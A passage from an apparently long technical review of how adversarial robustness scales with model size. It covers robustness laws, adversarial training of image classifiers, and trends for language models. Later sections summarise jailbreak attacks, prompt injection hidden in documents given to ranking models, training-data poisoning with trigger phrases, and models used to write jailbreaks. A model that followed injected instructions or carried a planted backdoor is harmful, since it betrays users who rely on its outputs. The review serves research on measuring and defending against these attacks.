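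A classifier's Lipschitz constant L can change without changing any of its labels. For example, multiplying all of its scores by 1,000 multiplies L by 1,000 but leaves every label the same. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces L with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. This is the average safe radius, so it is much closer to what robustness studies measure. The paper proves that a classifier whose training error is below the best achievable error rate has a class stability of at most order √(p/(nd)), provided p is at least n and d is large. This upper bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, p. For continuous families of networks, the proof uses a related quantity based on scores.

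Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks between 128 and 2,048 units wide on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off. They expected this, because even the best possible classifier has a finite average distance to its decision boundary. The narrowest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 did not learn the training data well enough to be included, which left four widths. These results support the claim that larger networks can be more stable, but a curve that levels off does not follow √p.

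Bubeck and Sellke had to assume that no parameter is extremely large, and they showed that the law can fail without this assumption in three-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for two-layer networks without the assumption, up to a logarithmic factor. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification.

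### "Bigger Is Safer"

The theorem about prompts comes from Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*. It concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In the theorem, each task is a linear regression with d input numbers, and the prompt contains k solved examples. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that lets language models relate one token to another. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The bound is

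worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√k + terms of order 1/k,

where "risk" is the expected error and m is the dimension of each attention head, the length of the vectors that the head compares. If a user accepts a fixed amount of extra risk, the term with √(d/m) allows a ρ proportional to √m. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safe radius is at least a constant times √m.

The proof does not derive the dependence on m. Zhang and colleagues refer to a lemma about how sensitive the model's prediction is to the task, but the lemma's formula contains only the examples, the test input and the noise. The appendix introduces the factor √(d/m) "under the linear multi-head scaling assumptions used throughout the paper". The dependence is harder to explain because another lemma states that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula does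 not involve m. Zhang and colleagues checked their derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but this only confirms that the conclusions follow from the premises.

The ρ² term also limits the guarantee, because at some value of ρ it uses up the permitted extra risk by itself, however large m is. The guaranteed radius below uses the constants that Zhang and colleagues give, with 20 input dimensions, 20 examples and a permitted extra risk of 0.5, and leaves out the terms of order 1/k.

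| Head dimension m | Guaranteed radius | Growth from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.16 | |
| 16 | 0.31 | × 1.97 |
| 64 | 0.59 | × 1.89 |
| 256 | 0.99 | × 1.69 |
| 1,024 | 1.41 | × 1.42 |
| No limit | 2.11 | |

A square-root law would double the radius in every row. The bound therefore implies a curve that starts with an exponent near one half and then flattens.

Zhang and colleagues tested the square root on synthetic regression tasks with the same five values of m and eight random seeds. They deliberately used conditions that break the theorem's assumptions, such as heavy-tailed noise and short prompts. On logarithmic axes the slope was 0.453, so the radius grew about 12-fold over the range, compared with 16-fold for √m. They attribute the shortfall to the broken assumptions, though the ρ² term would also lower the slope. The simulation supports a slope near one half for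 this simplified model, but it does not settle how large m must be in practice. At ρ = 1, one sizing rule in the paper gives a head dimension of 65 and another gives 34.

They then tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, from what they count as five families. Each model saw a few texts labelled SAFE or UNSAFE and had to label a new one. The researchers mislabelled some of the examples and defined the safe radius as the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three seeds. They describe this as a qualitative stress test, because flipping labels does not match the shift in the theorem. The main results are for Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions.

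| Model | m | Layers | Safe radius, 4 examples | Safe radius, 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3B | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7B | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

For prompts with four examples, the main text gives a slope of 0.276 against total parameters, with an R² of 0.999. Such a high R² seems inconsistent with the 3B model tolerating more than the 7B, but according to the appendix, the fit covers only "0.5B–3B". It therefore uses just three models, too few for a high R² to mean much, and omits the 7B, the one model that broke the trend.

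Even for those three models, the radii in the table do not reproduce the published figures. Ordinary least-squares fits on logarithmic axes give these results.

| Models in the fit | Examples in the prompt | Slope | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| All four | 4 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 8 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| All four | 8 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With eight examples, adding the 7B model leaves almost no trend.

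For these models, the theorem predicts that the radius should rise by a factor of 1.41 after the smallest model and then stay the same, since m is 64 for the smallest and 128 for the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3B model's lead to its greater depth and suggest multiplying m by the number of layers. That would still predict equal radii for the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same m and the same number of layers, but with four examples their radii were 0.40 and 0.57. In two other families, the larger models had smaller radii. The radius fell from 0.30 at 590 million parameters to 0.20 at 1.3 billion in Cerebras-GPT, and from 0.31 at 1.4 billion to 0.22 at 6.9 billion in Pythia.

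The measurements are also coarse, because with four examples the share of wrong labels can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. The gap between 0.57 and 0.60 may therefore be noise. Both values exceed 0.5, the largest share tested, according to the paper. A model that still answers correctly when most of the labels are wrong is probably relying on what it had already learned about safe and unsafe text. The 0.5B model also reached 0.60 on a second task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and Zhang and colleagues dismissed that result as "pseudo-robustness" for this reason.

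### From a bound to a curve

The universal law is a lower bound on L, so many different trends can satisfy it. Suppose the bound falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 as a network grows. L could start at 10 and halve at each step, stay at 10, or climb from 10 to 20, and it would satisfy the bound in every case. The law rules out values of L that are too low for the size of the network, but it does not imply that L will fall as the network grows.

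Some models do stay above the bound. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One kind met the law once it had about nd parameters, while the other, called random features, remained non-robust at every size. Measured Lipschitz constants vary as well:

- In untrained networks, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) reports that L fell as one over the square root of the width. The parameter count of a deep, fully connected network grows with the square of its width, so this is an exponent of about one quarter in N.
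- In small trained networks, where an exact calculation was possible, L rose slightly with width, according to *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020).
- *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found that bounds on L peaked near the size at which a network can just fit its training data. A single power law cannot describe a peak.

The law also holds n fixed. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues and increase model size and data in equal proportion, n/p stays constant and the bound does not fall as models grow.

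It is doubtful that the law applies to language models. It covers only models that fit their training data below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid its conclusion. Von Berg and colleagues argue that current language models have enough capacity to reach almost zero training loss. But the largest Pythia model has only one parameter for every 25 training tokens. If each token counts as a data point, the model is far from having the surplus of parameters that the law is about.

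Even if L fell as 1/√N, the ASR might fall at a different rate. An attack that can move the input by a fixed distance can succeed only on inputs whose score is closer to zero than L times that distance. Suppose this product is 0.8 for the smallest model and halves with every fourfold increase in size. If the scores' distances from zero are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the ASR can be at most 80%, then 40%, then 20%, which matches an exponent of one half. If scores near zero are rarer, so that a share t² of them lies within t of zero, the limits are 64%, 16% and 4%, and the exponent is one. A chat model's prompts are also text, which has no obvious measure of distance.

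The square root in "Bigger Is Safer" is even further from a curve in the parameter count N, because m does not measure model size. In the Qwen2.5 models, m doubles once while N grows 14-fold. In the simplified model, Zhang and colleagues assume that N is proportional to m² for a fixed number of layers and heads. A radius proportional to √m would then grow as N^(1/4), so the theorem would support an exponent of one quarter.

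### What would support an exponent of one half

A fit supports an exponent of one half only if the exponent was free to take other values and the result excludes alternatives such as one quarter and one. This is fairly easy if the curve has no floor. If the ASR is 40% at 1 billion parameters, an exponent of one half predicts 12.6% at 10 billion and an exponent of one quarter predicts 22.5%. A test with 400 prompts is enough to distinguish the two.

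A floor makes the exponents much harder to tell apart, because a higher floor can offset a steeper exponent. With a floor of 14.4%, an exponent of one half also gives 22.5% at 10 billion. At 100 billion, the two curves are still only about 4 percentage points apart, barely more than the test's margin of error.

The universal law allows a more demanding test because it relates model size to the amount of data. If networks follow √(nd/p), four times as many parameters should halve L, four times as much data should double it, and increasing both fourfold should leave it unchanged. Researchers could test this on small image classifiers. They would randomise a set share of the labels, so that the noise level is known, and train every network until its error is below that level by the same margin. They would also need to measure L or the average safe radius directly, along with the ASR, to see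 whether L and the ASR fall at the same rate. If all three predictions held over several orders of magnitude, that would support an exponent of one half for that type of network and attack. A good fit of c + a/√N to the ASR of a few chat models would not test any of these predictions.

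## Fits for image classifiers trained against attacks

Small image classifiers take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them, and two groups have done so to fit scaling laws for robustness. Both groups trained their networks to resist attack and used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square.

### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a computer adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its loss on the training images. In adversarial training, it first attacks each image and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked version. The goal is to find

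min over θ of the average, over all images, of max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where x is an image, y is its label and δ is a change within the permitted limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move. Finding it exactly is too hard, so the computer approximates it with a few small steps, each of which shifts the pixels in a direction that raises the loss. With ten steps per image, training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, by the count of Bartoldson and colleagues. Researchers also train language classifiers this way.

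Training classifiers against attacks partly works. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, gives a robust accuracy of 44% for a network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 and 71% for the best one from 2023. Both figures are for AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel.

### Robust accuracy against compute

Debenedetti and colleagues studied how far additional computing power could improve that number. They trained WideResNets, a standard type of image network, in four sizes from 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss function (two versions), the activation function (two), the number of attack steps during training (five values from one to ten), the training schedule (two) and whether the training data included a million synthetic images. Combining these choices in every possible way gives 320 networks (4 × 2 × 2 × 5 ×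 2 × 2), whose training compute spanned a factor of about 100.

The researchers then divided the compute range into 19 bins, took the most robust network in each and fitted a power law to these winners:

robust accuracy = k × (training compute)^0.01.

The fit had an R² of 0.76. The exponent is so small that a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.047. That would take a network from 57.4% to 60.1%, which was the best result in the study.

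The exponent also implies how many times more compute a network at 60% robustness would need to reach a higher target, as the table shows. Since the exponent is published to only two decimal places, the outer columns show the results for the lowest and highest values that would round to it.

| Target | Exponent 0.015 | Exponent 0.010 | Exponent 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61% | 3 times | 5 times | 27 times |
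| 65% | 210 times | 3,000 times | 9 million times |
| 70% | 29,000 times | 5 million times | 25 trillion times |

All three columns support the conclusion that adding compute alone is a very inefficient way to improve robustness, but none gives a usable estimate of the compute needed to reach 70%. Zekai Wang and colleagues had already reached 70.69% in 2023 with the largest of the four network sizes. They trained it for 2,000 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training set), compared with at most 400 in the study, so they used roughly five times as much compute. The main difference was that they had 50 million synthetic images instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs that used synthetic images. Their curve shows how accuracy changes with compute when the amount of data hardly changes.

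Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One of their 320 configurations copied a leading method with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%. Their version reached 59.92%, even after they had checked the code, architecture and settings. This gap of 3.7 points is larger than the whole gain along the fitted curve, which implies that closing it would take about 375 times the compute. They suspect that such methods depend on small details of the training setup. Training one of the largest networks took over 16 days on four GPUs, so they could not measure how much results vary between identical runs, and the curve has no confidence intervals.

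### Model size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues used one training method, close to that of Zekai Wang and colleagues, and varied only the network's size and the training data. Their 238 training runs covered eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and seven sets of images of different quality.

They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and zero would mean that the statistics match perfectly. The seven sets ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, the fitted law is

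L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + F)^0.16.

The loss L combines errors on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. In the fitted curve for L, the first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and the third is the floor, the lowest loss the curve can reach. Lower-quality images raise the floor and reduce the benefit of adding more images. The researchers converted losses to robust accuracies using a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which matched their measurements closely (R² = 0.98).

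They estimated the constants in two stages. The five that do not involve quality came from 40 runs on the best set of images, minus 12 runs of small networks on large datasets, where the losses were higher than the formula allowed. Putting such runs back changed the constants only slightly. The two quality exponents came from three other sets. The researchers then checked the law on two more sets, and it predicted the losses on both accurately. One of them, with an FID of 1.76, was nearly the same quality as sets used in the fit. The other was a harder test, because its FID of 14.26 was twice that of the worst set in the fit. The formula failed on the worst images of all, with an FID of 35.54, so the researchers devised a more complex one that could cover all seven sets.

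They also used the law to design new networks. According to the law, the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point above the previous record. Their largest run had 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, five times as many images as any run used to fit the constants. The published constants predict a robust accuracy of 73.7% for this network under the attack used for fitting, or about 72.7% under the slightly stronger AutoAttack. Its measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, about a point above the forecast, perhaps because the researchers had mixed some real photographs into the training data.

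### The ceiling

The next table applies the law to larger budgets, each split optimally between network size and data. The figures are again for the attack used to fit the law.

| Training compute (operations) | Best existing images (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²³ | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| 10²⁵ | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
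| No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The often-quoted ceiling of 90% assumes unlimited compute and an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. With the best images Bartoldson and colleagues had, the ceiling is 84%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of 2024.

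The ceiling is much less certain than the forecasts for nearby budgets. The more complex formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling from 90% to 87%. Converting the floor to an accuracy also requires extending the straight line well beyond its data, since the lowest loss among the fitted runs is about 0.73 by the law's estimate.

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked for a reason some attacked images might be impossible to classify. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. On average, they labelled 64% of the attacked versions correctly. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody checked, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The attack had made some images unrecognisable and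 others clearly look like something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog.

This estimate is close to the law's 89.8%, but partly by luck. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which means that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so the attack caused only some of their errors. The team also made a stricter count, with GPT-4 as a fourth rater. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave it the original label. By this standard 727 images were invalid, which is 7% of the test set and suggests a limit nearer 93%. The human study is good evidence for a ceiling below 100%, but not enough to tell whether that ceiling is 87%, 90% or 93%.

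### Why these fits are firmer than most

A ceiling fitted to a few points can result from the choice of curve, but here the invalid images are a separate reason to expect one.

The measurements are also unusually good. The scaling runs of Bartoldson and colleagues share one training method and one type of network, so differences between them mostly reflect size, data and data quality. Every network was tested with the same attack on the same 10,000 images. At a robust accuracy of 74%, a test of that size has a 95% interval of about 0.9 percentage points either way, compared with 5 points for a chat-model test with 400 prompts. Debenedetti and colleagues also had many runs and a fixed attack, but each point on their curve is the best result from a mixture of recipes, and their formula has no ceiling.

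### Other attacks and datasets

A law fitted to one attack may not hold for another. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares networks on two attacks. The usual attack limits the largest change to any pixel, and the other limits the combined change to all pixels (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Two of the networks are WideResNets that Zekai Wang and colleagues trained against the usual attack.

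| Network | Synthetic images | Usual attack | Combined-change attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |

The larger network, which was also trained on more data, did 3.4 points better than the smaller one against the attack used in training, but slightly worse against the other attack. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but a forecast based on the training attack would have wrongly predicted an improvement against the other one.

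The numbers do not carry over to other datasets either. On CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of images into 100 classes, RobustBench lists 42.67% robust accuracy for the recipe that reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10. A law for CIFAR-100 would need new constants and probably a new ceiling, since the share of images that an attack can make unrecognisable depends on the images and on how much the attack may change them. On ImageNet, for example, the standard limit on that change is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and other types of network.

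### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The record has hardly improved since these studies. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, at 73.71%. But the leaderboard may be missing newer work. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, none published after 2024.

Papers from 2026 report results both above and below the record. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and 50 million synthetic images. Their method trains the classifier to imitate the internal representations of an image generator, which raised the result by 0.7 points over the same network without it.

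Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a score of 76.4% after replacing the record-holding network's final classification step and retraining only the new part. The original network scored 74.1% in his test, which used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and his own combination of attacks. The 2.3-point gain may not last, because the new step contains abrupt switches that make it hard for standard attacks to find the best direction. Wang designed his test to get around them, but someone may find a better attack. That happened to MeanSparse, an earlier addition to the same network, which scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to it cut this to 73.10%, below the score of the network without the addition.

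Under the law of Bartoldson and colleagues, a gain of 2.3 points at this level would otherwise take roughly ten times the compute. The law therefore implies two years of little progress if nobody pays for much larger training runs. Those two years are almost no evidence about the ceiling, which is still some 16 points away. The curve of Debenedetti and colleagues was a much worse forecast. Judging by its size and the number of training images, the record-holding network used roughly 34 times the compute of their largest run. Even with the most favourable rounding of the exponent, their curve would have required more than 700,000 times as much compute to get from 60.1% to 73.7%.

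## Fits and trends for language models

Few researchers can afford to train hundreds of language models, as the image studies did with small classifiers. Most use the model sizes that a developer has already released, which usually gives three to ten data points per model family. Most of these studies describe a trend without fitting a curve to it.

### Classifiers built from language models

Howe and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes. They turned the ten Pythia models and the five smallest Qwen2.5 models into classifiers by replacing the output layer. After this change, the Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of a task, such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review was positive. For each size, they plotted the median ASR of at least three training runs.

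Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. If that decline were a power law, its exponent would be about −0.22 or steeper. On spam, a power law with the same exponent would cut the attack success rate by more than half between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger model had the higher rate. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

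The Qwen2.5 results were even less clear. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two conversations was more harmless, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, made models of different sizes more alike.

None of these classifiers had any safety training. The chat versions of the same five Qwen2.5 models did, and when the researchers attacked them, the ASR fell at every step up in size. The researchers attribute this to the safety training, from which larger models may learn more. However, the study scores only questions that a model refused before any attack, and the smallest chat model refused only 56% of the harmful questions, while the largest refused 98%. The small and large models were therefore scored on different sets of questions.

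Howe and colleagues adversarially trained the classifiers in rounds to see how size interacts with training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

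Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR, so they made better use of each example. They still needed more computation overall, because each round takes more computation in a larger model. When a large model started with an advantage, the advantage lasted but did not grow.

Size mattered more when the attack changed after training. The attack used in training added text at the end of the input. When the researchers moved that text to 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no size was reliably robust. By contrast, training against a weak attack that used random text helped small models resist the main attack but did little for large ones.

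### Attack against defence

For Pythia models on the spam task, Howe and colleagues also plotted the computation an attacker needs for an ASR of 2% against the computation the defender uses for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its computation whenever the defender does. Every slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only twice as much computation when the defender uses four times as much. So at any fixed model size, the attacker gains if both sides double their computation.

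The curves for larger models lay higher and further to the left, which means that attackers needed more compute against a given amount of defence. If that shift continues, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending. This projection rests on models with fewer than 12 billion parameters, and the researchers did not say how large a model would have to be for this to happen. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

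### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. *HarmBench* compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences and found no correlation between model size and attack success rate within model families. That result covers six families, four attacks and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Success rates differed much more between families than within them, which suggests that training matters more than size.

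Under GCG, an attack that uses the model's own gradients, the attack success rate was 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 30.2% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The rate was much lower, 5.9%, for a different 7-billion-parameter model that had been adversarially trained against GCG.

But the *HarmBench* models span only a factor of ten in size, which makes a weak trend hard to see. Taken at face value, the two Llama 2 figures imply an exponent of −0.08 and an ASR of 26% at 70 billion parameters. They differ by only 1.6 points, though, and the 95% interval for a 400-prompt test is about ±4.5 points. The finding is good evidence against a steep decline in ASR with size, but not against a shallow one.

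*HarmBench* reports one exception to its rule, which is that the largest models had higher ASRs when asked to reproduce copyrighted text. For most requests the judge counts any clear attempt as a success, even an incompetent one, but for copyright it checks whether the text appears in the output. Small models probably failed because they had not memorised the text.

An earlier study had found that size did help one type of model. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful replies out of Anthropic's models. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. One type was trained from human feedback to score highly on a "preference model", a second model that predicts which replies people find less harmful. Models of this type were harder to attack at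 larger sizes. The other three types, including a plain language model, showed no trend with size.

The trend appears in the harmlessness scores that the preference model gave the conversations, but not in the crowdworkers' own ratings of how well their attacks had worked. Both measures have weaknesses. Human ratings varied, with low agreement among people who rated the same conversations (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect). The assistants, meanwhile, had been trained to score well with the preference model, and Ganguli and colleagues paired each assistant with a preference model of its own size. A larger assistant may therefore have become better at earning high scores as well as at resisting attacks.

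The trend was the opposite in distilled DeepSeek models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, tested five sizes on the *HarmBench* requests. The table gives the ASR for plain requests and three of the attacks.

| Parameters | Plain request | GCG | H-CoT | ZeroShot |
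| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 34.4% | 33.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| 7 billion | 40.9% | 43.1% | 43.7% | 40.4% |
| 8 billion | 41.6% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 38.6% |
| 14 billion | 41.6% | 35.9% | 46.0% | 33.2% |
| 32 billion | 40.0% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 34.4% |

The GCG figures are the most striking, rising from 33% to 55%. An ordinary least-squares line through the five GCG results climbs by 13 percentage points per decade, but the slope's 95% interval runs from −8 to 34. Leaving out the largest model lowers the slope to 6. H-CoT, an attack on the model's written reasoning, has a similar slope of 12 points per decade but a much narrower interval, from 10 to 14. The ZeroShot results do not rise.

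These models complied with about 40% of plain requests, so a large part of each attack success rate isn't due to the attack. GCG did worse than plain requests on the 14-billion-parameter model and 15 percentage points better on the 32-billion-parameter model. Most of the evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to GCG in particular comes from that 32-billion-parameter model. The five models are also not strictly one family, because DeepSeek built the 8-billion-parameter model on Llama and the others on Qwen2.5.

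Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT models lose less robustness as they grow. Their data cannot support this, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of the models they tested.

Work from late 2026 has not settled the matter. In *JailBound* (2026), attack success rates peaked at a middle size in three model families: 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. No straight line or simple power law can describe such a peak.

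*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ranked seven models from several families by size and by attack success rate (ASR). The rank correlation was −0.64, which suggests that larger models are more robust, but with only seven models the result could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had an ASR of 62%, compared with 31% for a Llama model less than half its size.

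### Instructions hidden in documents

A related attack hides instructions in a document that a language model is supposed to process. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested it on models that rank search results. The hidden text either told the model to choose the document (the "objective" attack) or redefined what counts as relevant (the "criteria" attack). The table shows how often the attacks reversed the model's choice between two documents.

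| Model | Objective attack | Criteria attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 99.1% | 71.0% |

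Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, with exceptions. The exceptions are large under the criteria attack, where the attack success rate for Qwen3 drops by 72 points between the two smallest models and then rises by 90 points between 8 and 14 billion parameters. More test prompts would not make this trend smooth, because each figure already comes from 4,096 comparisons, and a second set of search queries gave nearly the same values for the 1.7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

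The smallest Gemma model looks robust because it can hardly do the task. Its rankings scored 0.23 without any attack, compared with 0.51 for a simple keyword search. A model that does not follow the ranking instructions is unlikely to follow the hidden ones either. Two Flan-T5 models, which have a separate component for reading the input, were robust even though they ranked documents well, with ASRs of only about 4% under the objective attack. They had 0.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, so size made no difference between them.

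### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the prompt. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied Tk-Instruct models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They added 100 training examples designed to make the models treat any text mentioning a chosen phrase as positive.

The smallest model then mislabelled about 40% of negative texts containing the phrase, and the other two mislabelled nearly all of them. Because the attack success rate for those two was already close to 100%, the experiment could not show whether the 11-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 3-billion-parameter one. In a second experiment, meant to make the models produce useless output, the largest model was the least affected.

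Those mixed results led Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, to test 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. They then scored its behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. To the results they fitted

learned score = α + β log N,

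with a separate α for each series and an adjustment for the share of poisoned data. The separate constants matter because they make the slope β depend on comparisons within a series. A series that is more vulnerable at every size does not affect it.

| Poisoned data | Slope, all series | p-value | Slope, Gemma-2 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 |
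| Politically biased answers | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 |
| Code with a hidden flaw | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 |

If the regression uses the natural logarithm, as such regressions usually do, a tenfold increase in model size adds 0.145 to the score for harmful answers. This is the only study here that tests a slope against parameter count across many model families, and the slope is clearly positive for two of the three datasets.

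It is an average, however, and Gemma-2 goes the other way. Bowen and colleagues allowed for the fact that they had picked out this series after seeing the results, and still found a probability above 96% that larger Gemma-2 models were less vulnerable on the first two datasets. They point out that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison, which could produce the slope even if the larger ones were ordinary. Someone forecasting the vulnerability of the next model in a new series would not know which slope to use. (The vocabulary is no help. Wan and colleagues use "inverse scaling" for larger models being easier to poison, and Bowen and colleagues use it for Gemma-2, where they are harder.)

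Both studies used the same fine-tuning data for every model size. Developers who train a model from scratch usually give a larger one more data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share of the total. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested this case with models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

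Whether that counts as a trend depends on the unit. An attacker needs roughly the same number of documents at every model size, which gives an exponent near zero. The share of the training data an attacker needs is roughly inversely proportional to model size, which gives an exponent near −1. The number is a better measure of the attacker's effort, while the share better indicates how well a filter that removes a fixed fraction of bad documents would protect the model.

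### Capability instead of size

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models write jailbreaks and studied how the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target, rather than on parameter counts. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that the models would agree to attack, then tested them on 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. For each pair, they recorded the highest ASR that any of four attack methods achieved on 50 requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

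They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is the difference between their log-odds:

δ = ln(a/(1−a)) − ln(t/(1−t)).

For each target they then fitted a logistic curve:

ln(ASR/(1−ASR)) = kδ + b.

The slope k measures how much a stronger attacker raises the ASR, and b sets the ASR when attacker and target are equally capable. Each curve is fitted to 23 points, one for each of the 22 attackers and one for a plain request, which is treated as an attacker that guesses at random. No study of model size has nearly as many points for one family. But the points are noisy, because an ASR near 50% measured on 50 requests has a 95% interval of about 14 percentage points either way.

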